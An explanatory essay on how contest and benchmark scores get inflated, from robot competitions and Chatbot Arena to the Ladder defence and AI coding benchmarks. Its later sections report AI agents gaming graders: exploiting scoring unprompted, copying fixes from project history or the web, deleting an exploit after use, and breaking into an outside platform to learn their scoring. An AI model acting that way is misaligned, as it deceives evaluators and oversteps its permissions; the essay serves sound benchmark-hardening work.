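In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, each report of an object was a guess, so robots made many attempts within a single run. A report earned a point if it gave the right object type and position. DARPA's *Competition Rules* (2021) limited the number of reports "to discourage false reports", allowing 25 for the 20 objects in each preliminary run and 45 for the 40 objects in the final run. A wrong report lost no points but counted towards the limit.

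The cap mattered because DARPA told teams within a second whether a report had scored. With unlimited reports, a team could have tried all ten types of object at one spot, or shifted the reported location a few metres at a time. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021), a team's account of its entry, gives a limit of 40 reports per run, apparently from an earlier round, and explains that this limit made brute force impossible.

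With 45 reports allowed for 40 objects, a team that found everything could make only five mistakes. The winner found 23 objects, so it could have sent 22 wrong reports without losing a point. The cap still limited teams because there were so many false alarms. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), which describes an entry in the virtual contest, explains that the robots usually collected more candidates than the team could report, so a program had to choose between them. The program dropped any candidate close to a successful report of the same type, since the team had probably scored that object already, and any candidate close to a failed report of the same type. DARPA's instant feedback therefore helped the program decide what to report next, although nobody in a real collapsed mine could provide such feedback.

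In the physical contest, a person could choose which detections to report. The Australian team CSIRO Data61 set its detectors to accept many false alarms, used software to reduce the number of candidates, and had an operator check the remaining ones before sending them. According to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), the team tied for the top score and came second only because its last successful report came later than the winner's.

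For its Triage Challenge, in which robots look for injured people, DARPA put a price on false reports. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) allow one report per casualty in the simplest course, and teams can't withdraw it. Every five seconds, the scoring system counts the casualties found so far (L) and subtracts half a point for each false one (K). With C casualties and T five-second intervals, the score is:

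100 × [sum of (L − 0.5K) over all intervals] / (C × T), or zero if the sum is negative

If a correct report earns one point and a false one loses half a point, a report with probability q of being right is worth sending when q − 0.5(1 − q) is positive, or when q is above one third. Under the Subterranean Challenge's cap on reports, a team with reports to spare should have sent even a candidate with a 1% chance of being right. A penalty therefore discourages wild guesses throughout the run, whereas a cap does so only when reports are scarce. The penalty doesn't deter a team whose total is already well below zero, because further false reports can't lower its score.

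### The best run or the average

DARPA has also combined scores from whole runs in different ways. At the 2019 Tunnel Circuit, an early round of the Subterranean Challenge, teams ran each of two courses twice, and only the better score on each course counted, according to Robohub's *Exploring the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. In the Triage Challenge, the prizes for single skills depend on the average score of a team's first two runs.

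Suppose one robot finds ten objects in both runs, while another finds 14 and then four. The second robot wins if only the better run counts, but the first wins if the runs are averaged. Counting the better run makes sense for experimental machines, because a loose cable in one run then doesn't ruin a good design's score. A fire brigade would probably prefer the robot with the better average. Counting the best result also rewards luck, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

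### The best of 27

Imagine that a developer tests N versions of a model that are all equally good, so their scores differ only by chance. The size of the chance differences is given by the standard deviation, s. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest will on average exceed the models' true level by these amounts:

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
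| 2 | 0.56s |
| 4 | 1.03s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 27 | 2.00s |
| 50 | 2.25s |

A single score has about a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard deviations too high. With 27 scores, the chance that at least one does is a little under half (1 − 0.977²⁷). Most of the gain from picking the best score comes from the first few versions, since going from 10 to 50 adds only 0.7 standard deviations.

Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena in March 2025 and could choose which score to publish. Users of the site vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the operator calculates ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* combines records of two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also collected their own sample between January and March 2025, which revealed the unreleased models.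 Google had ten unreleased models, Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, and university laboratories had none.

The researchers measured the effect directly by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticise. They began the study after noticing that the site showed their model to users less often than rivals' models.

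The 17-point gap between the copies must be chance. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, which implies a standard error (s) of about 11 points if these are the usual 95% margins. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 22 points too high. That is enough to gain several places, although a model with a true lead of 22 points would win only about 53% of comparisons.

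*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a simulation with larger effects, but its figures are inconsistent. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Even the smaller gain would require an s of about 27, more than double the noise in the Aya experiment. The simulation is therefore plausible only if the versions also differ in quality.

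### What the operator replied

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena, which runs the site, puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink to zero as new votes arrive. It also correctly notes that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two scores can publish whichever is higher by chance.

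LMArena also makes a stronger argument, that any large gain must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. Suppose the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has one of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22, and the best of 27 will score about 45 points above the average version. Noise accounts for 10² / (20² + 10²), or one fifth, of that lead, which is 9 points. New votes will remove those 9 points, but the other 36 will remain because the site's users do prefer that version.

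A rival whose models are as good on average, but who submitted only one, would still be 36 points behind. Whether that is unfair depends on who could submit more. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, that it published its policy in March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. The researchers inferred from the pattern of private tests that only certain developers knew about this option. The programmer Simon Willison criticised an earlier statement from the site for not addressing the main problem. He argued that developers who can hide their lower scores have an incentive to game the leaderboard, and that the public loses useful information about their other models.

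Developers that test more versions also collect more of the users' questions. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, the researchers increased Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mix, and the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. The result still suggests that developers can use the questions to prepare their models.

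The researchers want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit the number of versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead planned to mark a score "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A developer who tested exactly ten would avoid the label and still get about three quarters of the benefit from luck that testing 27 would give. Publishing every score would be more useful because readers could see how many versions a developer had tried and adjust for it.

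### How scores reveal hidden answers

New votes can correct a lucky score on Chatbot Arena. A fixed set of hidden questions has no such correction, and a competitor who keeps submitting answers can gradually work out what the set contains. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit many sheets of random answers.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
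3. Answer each question the way most of those sheets do.

Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 500 random sheets, the final sheet should get about 58% right without anyone reading a question. The advantage grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers, so quadrupling the submissions doubles it. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The final sheet did well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

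Kaggle already ranked the final entries on a second hidden set, which protected the prizes but left the public leaderboard open to inflated scores. It also limited how often competitors could submit and rounded the scores to five decimal places. The rounding was far too fine to help, because the attack works as long as scores are accurate to about 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 answers.

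### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the competitor's previous best. The organiser first chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate its score on the hidden answers, without publishing it.
2. Compare it with the competitor's best published score.
3. If it is higher by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it.
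4. Otherwise, show the old score again.

With a one-point margin, a competitor's published score of 80% stays the same if the next submission gets 80.6% or 50%, but rises to 81% if it gets 81.3%. The competitor therefore can't tell which of two small changes helped, and the attack depends on that information. The published score can also change only about 100 times, however many submissions the competitor makes. Small improvements still show up once they add up to more than the margin.

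The right margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates it. This version compares the new answers with the previous best, question by question, and divides the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of questions. Under their attack, the remaining error was no larger than the amount by which the best random sheet beats chance through luck. For 500 sheets and 4,000 answers, that is about 2.4 points instead of 8. The Ladder therefore stops competitors from reconstructing the answers, but it can't remove the advantage of having many attempts.

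The Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the only change in the final top ten was that sixth and eighth place swapped. The contest had shown little overfitting to begin with, so this result doesn't show how well the Ladder protects against it.

A competitor with several accounts can get around the simple version of the Ladder, since each account has its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest attaching the Ladder to each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, which works even if organisers can't tell who owns an account.

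Reusing a test has often done less harm in practice than the theory allows. Sculley and colleagues were "deeply surprised" by studies of ImageNet, a much-used image benchmark, and of Kaggle's public leaderboards, which found that rankings stayed much the same on new data even after thousands of people had used the tests. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that competitors who use the score only to check whether a new entry is clearly better than their last are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. That wouldn't protect a leaderboard against someone who wrote a program to exploit every small change in the score.

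For some contests, Kaggle now has stronger protection than a second hidden set. Besides running programs offline, it can collect the test data after the deadline. Sculley and colleagues give the example of the Konwinski Prize, a programming contest in which the organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on software problems that people reported during that time. Competitors can't exploit feedback from those problems because they get none while they can still change their entries, but they have to wait months for the result.

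### One try, several tries and ten in a row

Repeated attempts are sometimes what a test should measure. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If tries are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success per try has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. The chance that all k tries succeed is pᵏ, where p is the chance of success per try, so a model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

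The chance that at least one of several tries succeeds is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a success and the failures do no harm. For example, a mathematician with a proof checker can throw away nine bad proofs and keep the tenth. The success rate for a single try matters more to someone who asks a medical question and can't tell which of ten answers is correct.

A machine that works unattended has to succeed every time, so NIST's tests for response robots require repetitions in a row. Ten successes in a row are good evidence but leave some doubt, because a robot that succeeds only 74% of the time will pass a ten-repetition test about one time in 20.

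The formula can mislead if evaluators apply it to an average over different tasks. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task:

| Model | One try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves any task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

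Two models can perform equally well on one try, yet one can be far better for a user who can check the answers and far worse for one who can't. Evaluators should therefore estimate the chance of success separately for each task, then average across tasks.

A developer can also make a model look better by publishing its five-try score next to a rival's one-try score. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on one try would score 83% if one success in five tries were enough. Averaging several trials, as researchers did with three per task on Terminal-Bench, doesn't inflate the score this way, because it still measures success on one try, only more precisely.

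The number of tries in a dangerous-capability evaluation should be based on how many an attacker could make. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each try, about 90% of ten-try evaluations will record no successes. An attacker who can try 300 times without being caught would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once, and a higher chance if each failure reveals something about the target. An evaluator who can't run hundreds of tries could split the attack into stages and measure each one, because a score of zero on the whole attack would understate the danger of a model that often completes every stage but the last.

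## Interference with the field, the equipment and the scorer

An entrant can also raise its score by changing what is used to measure it. A micromouse can push a wall aside to shorten its route instead of finding a better one, and an AI agent can pass a test without doing the work by altering the program that marks it. Robot contest rules forbid physical tampering, and officials can watch for it. AI tests need other protection because the agent may run on the same computer that holds the scoring material.

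### Walls, gates and scales

Billingsley's 1981 micromouse rules, reprinted in Robots and Systems, also covered contact with the maze. Builders could choose how their mouse sensed the walls, but it could not push on any wall with more than one newton of force, roughly the weight of 100 grams. It also could not step over a wall or leave anything in the maze. Judges could bar a mouse that seemed likely to damage or dirty the maze, and stop one whose erratic driving put the maze at risk.

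The force limit protected the walls, which kept the contest fair because every mouse ran in the same maze. A mouse could still feel its way with light strips of brass, as Sterling Mouse had done. The ban on leaving things behind kept the maze clean for the next mouse. It also meant that a mouse couldn't mark the passages it had tried, so it had to store that information on board.

Judges could easily see a dropped object or a mouse climbing a wall, but not how hard a mouse pushed. A one-kilogram mouse with moderately good tyres can push with about five newtons before its wheels slip, so an ordinary collision might have exceeded the force limit. The rules included no method for measuring force, though a judge could have driven a mouse against a spring balance beforehand. The rules also contain no example of a mouse that had damaged a maze.

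In the FIRST Tech Challenge, FIRST's contest for smaller robots, the field has moving parts and loose game pieces. FIRST's *Team Update 15* (2025) lists three ways of misusing the pieces: placing them to block an opponent's access to part of the field, putting them somewhere unreachable, such as under the ramp or the goal, and using one to hold the gate open. A referee can see a wedged gate even after the robot has driven away. But pieces also roll under ramps by accident, and all three examples include the word "intentionally", so the referee must also judge intent. The update doesn't report whether any team had tried these tricks.

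A team can also evade an inspection without tampering with the scales. Suppose a team in FIRST's larger contest brings 175 pounds of equipment, 25 more than an inspection allows. It could pass inspection with mechanism A, play a match, pass again with mechanism B, and keep switching. The robot would be legal at every inspection, but the team would be using more equipment than the limit allows. Rule I5 in FIRST's *Inspection & Eligibility Rules* forbids using re-inspection in this way.

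Inspectors can detect this breach only from the sequence of inspections, and even that may be ambiguous. A team may go back to its old mechanism because the new one broke, which is allowed and produces the same A, B, A sequence. The lead inspector therefore asks the team why it made the changes. If it was evading the limit, the inspector and the team choose one configuration for the rest of the event. These are FIRST's worked examples, not reports of what teams did.

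### A grader within reach

A robot can't normally reach the referee's scoresheet, but an AI agent can sometimes reach the equivalent. SWE-bench, a widely used family of programming tests, gives an agent a real bug report and a copy of the project's code. The agent submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies it in a container, an isolated software environment, and runs the project's tests there.

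*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in this procedure. The grader restores the official test files before running them, but it keeps other files that the patch added, and some of those can change how the results are reported. In the paper's demonstration, nine added lines made almost every task count as solved while the bugs remained.

They reviewed earlier incidents of this sort and sorted the causes into eight recurring patterns:

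| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | Agent and grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests alongside files from the agent |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read the reference solution | NetArena published 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Running untrusted input | The grader executes the agent's answer as code | Database tasks in AgentBench |
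| Instructions to an AI judge | The judge may obey text inside the answer it is grading | WebArena didn't separate answers from the judge's instructions |
| Weak text matching | The grader accepts any reply that contains the right words | Short answers in WebArena |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The grader checks something other than success | MLE-bench didn't treat a crash of its grader as a failed attempt |
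| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE read scores from a place open to the agent |
| Excessive permissions | The agent can do things the task doesn't require | A part of AgentBench could control other software on its host |

The categories overlap. Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified as their example of poor isolation, but they classify it under trusting untrusted output in their list of major flaws. Flaws can also combine. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark alone, but they make any other weakness more serious.

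### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for these flaws. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader reads anything an entrant controls. It then searches for the eight patterns, partly by running programs that scan code for known dangers. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it to see how many tasks it can pass without solving them.

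The exploit has to start the benchmark the official way, use an ordinary agent and do only what a model could do during a real test. Without these conditions, the tool could have edited the final score, which would have proved nothing about the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Major flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 500 | Trusting output |
| SWE-bench Pro | Programming | 731 | Poor isolation, trusting output |
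| FrontierSWE | Programming | 17 | Poor isolation, trusting output |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 75 | Answers within reach, scoring logic |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Poor isolation |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 89 | Poor isolation |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 369 | Trusting output |
| WebArena | Websites | 812 | Answers within reach, weak matching |
| NetArena | Computer networks | 5,030 | Running untrusted input |
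| AgentBench | Mixed | 903 | Running untrusted input |

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. It scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, because the tasks are so varied. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Isolation flaws were less common than some other kinds but tended to expose every task, so the number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how easily an agent can game it.

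These results show what an agent could do, not that published scores are fraudulent. BenchJack had instructions to attack and could read the grader's code, which an agent taking the test often can't. In the audit by Zhong and colleagues, models hacked 16% of tasks from the descriptions alone, which is closer to the conditions of an ordinary test. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring unprompted in more than 30% of runs.

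### Repairs that lasted and repairs that didn't

The researchers also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, almost none of the original exploits worked. But BenchJack audited the repaired versions and found new exploits, and the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among those that remained highly hackable.

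Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. The four benchmarks that improved had features such as strong isolation and a fixed format for the agent's output. If the agent and grader run in the same process, a repair can block one route, but the agent can still look for another. The organisers would have to move the grader, which means redesigning the benchmark.

The researchers alternated between attacking and repairing the four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) for three rounds. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They had chosen these four because the first repair worked well on them, so the other benchmarks would probably improve less. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more hackable tasks. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so it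 may have missed the same flaws in both roles.

Repairing a benchmark can introduce new faults. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes an audit of repaired programming environments. Some contained code that reported a passing test as failing before the bug was fixed, when the benchmark requires it to fail. Others treated the reference solution as a special case. An organiser who checked only that the reference solution passed would have approved them. People therefore need to read the repairs as well as run them, and to give the repaired benchmark a new version number.

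### Fixes left in a project's history

Programmers usually record a project's history in Git, which saves each set of changes as a commit. SWE-bench makes a task from an old bug by going back to the version just before the fix. But the containers still held later commits, including the fix. In 2025, it emerged that agents were looking up the fix there.

Members of the SWE-bench team said that they had written code to hide the later history, but it hadn't worked. They said that only recent models had begun to use the loophole, and only on a small fraction of tasks. The team repaired the containers. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) confirmed that the SWE-bench Verified containers no longer included the later history, but found that the SWE-bench Pro containers still did.

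The leak's effect on scores varies. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the affected models' scores on SWE-bench Pro by up to 6.9%. Wang and colleagues cite a more extreme case. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history.

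The internet gives agents a second route to the same fixes. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports a study by the coding company Cursor, which had another model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had searched the history. Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access:

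| Model | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its private benchmark as an alternative to public ones, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study.

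According to Jain, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. That is about 55% of all tasks. If the model could not have solved any of those tasks itself, its score would have fallen to about 32% without access to the fixes. It fell only to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks it had looked up. An evaluator who finds copied answers should therefore rerun the test with access to them blocked, because subtracting those answers would greatly understate the model's ability.

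Looking through a project's history can be legitimate. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent working from a bug report that suggested an old fault had returned. The agent searched the history for the original fix, found a commit with the change it needed and copied it almost line for line. A careful programmer might well do the same with a commit made before the bug report, but no programmer working at the time could have seen a later one.

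Benchmark makers can remove only the later commits, as *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) did. This keeps the test realistic, but an older commit may still contain the answer. Cursor instead replaced the whole history with a single commit. The agent then can't find the answer in older or later commits, but it also can't use the history for legitimate help, which may explain part of the drop in Cursor's scores.

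Other clues are harder to remove. In one of Jain's examples, the agent had to repair a bug in a program called jq. The container also had a newer copy of jq without the bug. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. *Built on Broken Assumptions* similarly warns that the description of an installed package can name a future version.

Organisers also need to check that the cleanup worked, not just that the program ran. *Arctic-SWE* does this by confirming that no references to other versions or links to outside copies remain. This check revealed that the cleanup had been missing from an earlier run for 240 steps. The restrictions made some tasks impossible to grade, a drawback that organisers need to report.

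### Grading outside the agent's environment

*SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks with images, separates the agent from the grader in four steps:

1. Save the agent's patch and a record of what it did.
2. Discard the container in which it worked.
3. Start a clean container from a fixed copy and apply the patch to the original code.
4. Run the hidden tests with the network turned off.

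The agent never has access to the hidden tests or the developers' fix. Any changes it makes outside the patch disappear with its container, much as if every micromouse ran in a newly built maze.

A clean container wouldn't by itself have closed the SWE-bench loophole, because the grader still has to run the agent's patch, which can include files that interfere with the tests. The grader also needs to reject or restore files that the task gives an agent no reason to change, and to record the result somewhere the submitted code can't write.

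Separating grading from the agent's workspace is harder when the agent's work can't be reduced to a patch. Gupta and colleagues note that Terminal-Bench grades agents in the container where they worked. If the task is to set up a server, the finished server is the answer, and moving it might break it. If the result is a file, an organiser can copy it out; otherwise, they can inspect the running system from outside. The organiser should supply the inspection tools, because the agent may have replaced the ones in the container.

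Moving work between environments creates its own errors, which can make a model look much less capable than it is. Zheng and colleagues tested the model GLM 5.1 with a minimal connection between its harness and the SWE-bench grader. 69.1% of its patches could not be applied, and it solved 19.3% of the tasks. With a complete connection, in which the benchmark's own software collected the changes from the project's files, fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply and the score rose to 71.2%.

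The agent's environment also needs a secure outer boundary. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside platform in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how they were scored.

### Checks before release and after each run

Wang and colleagues turned their eight patterns into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. Six of its seven groups cover isolation, input handling, AI judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. Organisers should, for example, make test files read-only, never run an agent's answer as code, and block any internet address the task doesn't need. The last group covers attacking their own benchmark before release. Organisers should consider what would happen if the agent controlled each thing the grader reads, and should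 also run an agent that does nothing.

The checklist takes little effort to use but depends on the reviewer noticing the problem. BenchJack is more thorough, and a working exploit is hard to dispute. But it needs the benchmark's code and enough computing time to run the attack. Organisers also need to repeat the audit when they change the grader or when much stronger models appear.

After a run, organisers can compare the final state of the environment with the state they expect. If they recorded a hash of each file that should stay untouched, they can tell whether any of those files differ at the end. Like checking the field after a match, this misses anything the entrant put back. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which one of Anthropic's models deleted its exploit after using it. As with FIRST's re-inspections, organisers also need a record of the steps in between, kept where the agent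 can't edit it.

Another model usually has to read that record. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming tasks built to be easy to game and compared three ways of catching agents that gamed them. AI judges were highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. Wang and colleagues consider such monitoring unreliable and expensive, since it works only after an agent has exploited the flaw. Both can be right, because the difficult cases are ambiguous, such as when an agent reads an old commit and then writes a similar fix.

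Organisers can also check submissions for copied answers. SWE-bench (2025) compared past entries with the developers' fixes, ignoring comments in the code. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of an entry's patches, or about 34 of 500, contained the developers' fix word for word. Some matches are natural, because a small bug may have only one obvious repair. One entry had a match rate of 78.7%, but its makers had apparently uploaded the wrong file, with 2,236 answers instead of 500. Only 16 of the 500 answers that counted matched.

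The team planned to question any entry with more than 20% exact matches. An entry that started at the average could copy about 66 more fixes before reaching that threshold, which could raise its score by as much as 13 points. An agent that changed a variable name in each fix could copy all of them without producing an exact match.

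## Referees, judges and rules about intent

A program can detect when an agent's patch matches the developers' fix word for word, but someone still has to decide whether the agent copied it. Robot contests leave such decisions to referees, inspectors and judges, and the rules determine how much freedom these officials have. Some organisers try to list everything they forbid, while others also tell entrants not to exploit gaps in the list.

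### A literal rulebook with open-ended rules

FIRST tells teams that the text of its 2026 manual "means exactly, and only, what it says". It tells them not to guess at the authors' intent, rely on how earlier rules worked or ask what would happen in real life. Blue boxes in the manual explain the reasons for some rules, but if a box conflicts with a rule, the rule applies.

This gives thousands of teams the same notice of what they may build. It also keeps rulings consistent across nearly 200 events with different officials. If each head referee judged robots by their own idea of the game's purpose, a design could be legal at one event and illegal at another.

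But FIRST can't foresee everything, so the manual also contains rules that depend on intent. One forbids "egregious" behaviour that the other rules don't list. The head referee can respond with a yellow card, which is a warning, or a red card, which disqualifies the team from the match. Another rule forbids strategies clearly aimed at forcing opponents to break a rule. Several more raise the penalty if a violation is "strategic".

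The rule on catching fuel shows why point penalties alone don't deter a team. The hub sends scored fuel back onto the field, and a robot may not catch it before it touches something else. The basic penalty gives the opponents 5 points per instance, however many pieces the robot catches. Suppose a robot waits under the hub, catches 40 pieces in one continuous flow and later scores them all. It gains 40 points and its opponents gain 5. Even the 15-point foul for a strategic violation leaves it 25 points ahead. FIRST therefore adds a verbal warning and, for later strategic violations, a yellow card. It also warns that exploiting the definition of an "instance" will probably count as egregious and quickly lead to a red card.

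Examples make the open-ended rules more predictable. For example, a robot breaks the rule against forcing violations if it pushes an opponent from more than 48 inches (1.22 m) away to under the hub's exit so that the opponent catches fuel. Referees can judge distance more easily than motive. FIRST's *Conduct Rules* for 2020 gave five examples of egregious behaviour, while the 2026 manual gives twelve, including triggering the scoring sensors. More examples give teams more notice but make the rulebook longer. Past winners of FIRST's main mentoring award write in the manual that they would prefer "an understandable game with simpler rules".

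During a match, referees call the game rules as they see them. The head referee's decision is final, and no official may review video or photographs. Afterwards, a team can send two people, at least one a student, to ask about a ruling. The referees may not be able to explain it, because FIRST tells them not to keep their own notes on fouls. These rules probably keep matches on schedule, but a mistaken call usually stands.

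### Asking before the event

Teams can settle many doubts about the rules in advance through FIRST's public question system. In 2026, it opened on January 14, four days after teams first saw the game. FIRST answers questions about how a rule applies to a particular feature or action, such as whether a device with a certain gauge of wire complies with a named rule. The system also includes relevant questions from referees and inspectors, and anyone can search the answers.

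FIRST refuses to rule on vague situations, reconsider decisions from past events or review a robot's design for legality, so a team can't simply ask whether a part is legal. This limit is sensible because an inspector might find that the finished part differs from the description FIRST had approved.

The answers don't override the manual either. Teams can cite them in a discussion at an event, but the referees and inspectors decide. If a question exposes a problem in the text, FIRST can change the manual and announce the revision in a Team Update, so that teams have only one authoritative text to follow. The answers can also be wrong. FIRST's *Team Update 06* (2026) replaced the answer to question 31 with a corrected one.

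In a public system, a team that asks about a clever trick reveals it to every rival. But staying silent is risky in combat contests. RoboGames' *Combat Robot Rules* encourage safe innovation but warn that surprising the staff with "your brilliant exploitation of a loophole" may lead to disqualification before the first fight. Builders must also explain to the inspectors how their robot works. RoboJackets' *3lb Combat Robot Competition Rules* (2025), written for a contest in Atlanta, contain nearly the same warning.

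BattleBots' *Tournament Rules* (2016) required builders to ask BattleBots before building if the design rules didn't adequately cover their idea. BattleBots would tell them if the design broke a rule, but would not promise to accept the robot. BattleBots could also exclude a robot that met every written requirement if officials thought it was a hazard.

AI benchmarks could use a public question log too. A developer might ask whether an agent may read a project's older commits, and every other developer would see the answer before testing. The organisers should then add the answer to the rules and give the rules a new version number.

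### A part designed to break

Robots in the FIRST contest may extend only 12 inches (30.48 cm) beyond their frame and 30 inches (76.2 cm) in height, and the rules also restrict extending in more than one direction. A collision can push a part past these limits. Team Update 06, which FIRST published on January 30, 2026, waives the penalty for exceeding them if the damage is visible and certain conditions are met, so that a team whose robot is damaged in a collision isn't also penalized for it.

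An exception for accidents gives teams a reason to stage one. A builder could fit a weak pin that snaps at the first bump and lets an arm extend in an extra direction. FIRST denies the exception to any team that designs something to "break", and says the team will probably also face a penalty for egregious behaviour. The update doesn't mention any team having tried this.

| Situation | Ruling |
|---|---|
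| A restraint breaks in a collision and the climbing arm extends too high, but the robot doesn't climb with it | No penalty |
| A broken upright swings out too far, and the robot parks where it blocks opponents | 15-point foul |
| A damaged panel sticks out on one side, and the robot extends another way to collect fuel | No penalty |
| Hidden damage stops the robot from pulling in its intake, and it extends another way to climb | 15-point foul |
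| A team designs a part to break so that it can use the exception | No exception, and probably a card |

The upright broke by accident, but the team still gets a foul because its robot used the broken part to block opponents. The damage to the intake is also real, but the referee can't see it. The head referee may inspect the robot after the match and cancel the foul if the inspection confirms the damage. This gives the team a limited appeal, based on a broken part instead of a video.

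Proving that a team planned a breakage would be harder. An inspector could look for a part much weaker than those around it, or notice that the same part broke in every match. Neither sign would prove intent, because builders also make parts too weak by mistake.

### The net in the present box

A 2015 BattleBots dispute tested how far a builder could rely on a list of forbidden weapons. BattleBots Wiki's *Complete Control* recounts the fight between Derek Young's robot of that name and Chuck Pitzer's Ghost Raptor, which had a spinning bar. Complete Control entered the arena holding a gift box with a mocking note. Neither Pitzer nor the producers knew the box contained a net. When the spinning bar tore the box open, the net wrapped around the bar, and Ghost Raptor soon stopped moving.

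The referees halted the fight. Young argued that the rules banned certain materials and weapons but didn't mention nets. The officials ordered a rematch. During the rematch, Complete Control hit a seam in the floor, which damaged the robot and made it hard to steer, and all three judges picked Ghost Raptor as the winner.

Young was right that the rules didn't name nets. A Diffchecker comparison of the two years' design rules shows that the 2015 version prohibited "squirting glue, throwing out fishing line, ball bearings and such". He could also have said that his robot didn't throw anything, since Ghost Raptor's own weapon pulled out the net. But "and such" left the list open, and a net jams a spinning bar much as fishing line does. According to the wiki, BattleBots had always outlawed nets in its earlier television era. The referees therefore had grounds to disqualify Complete Control without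 inventing a rule.

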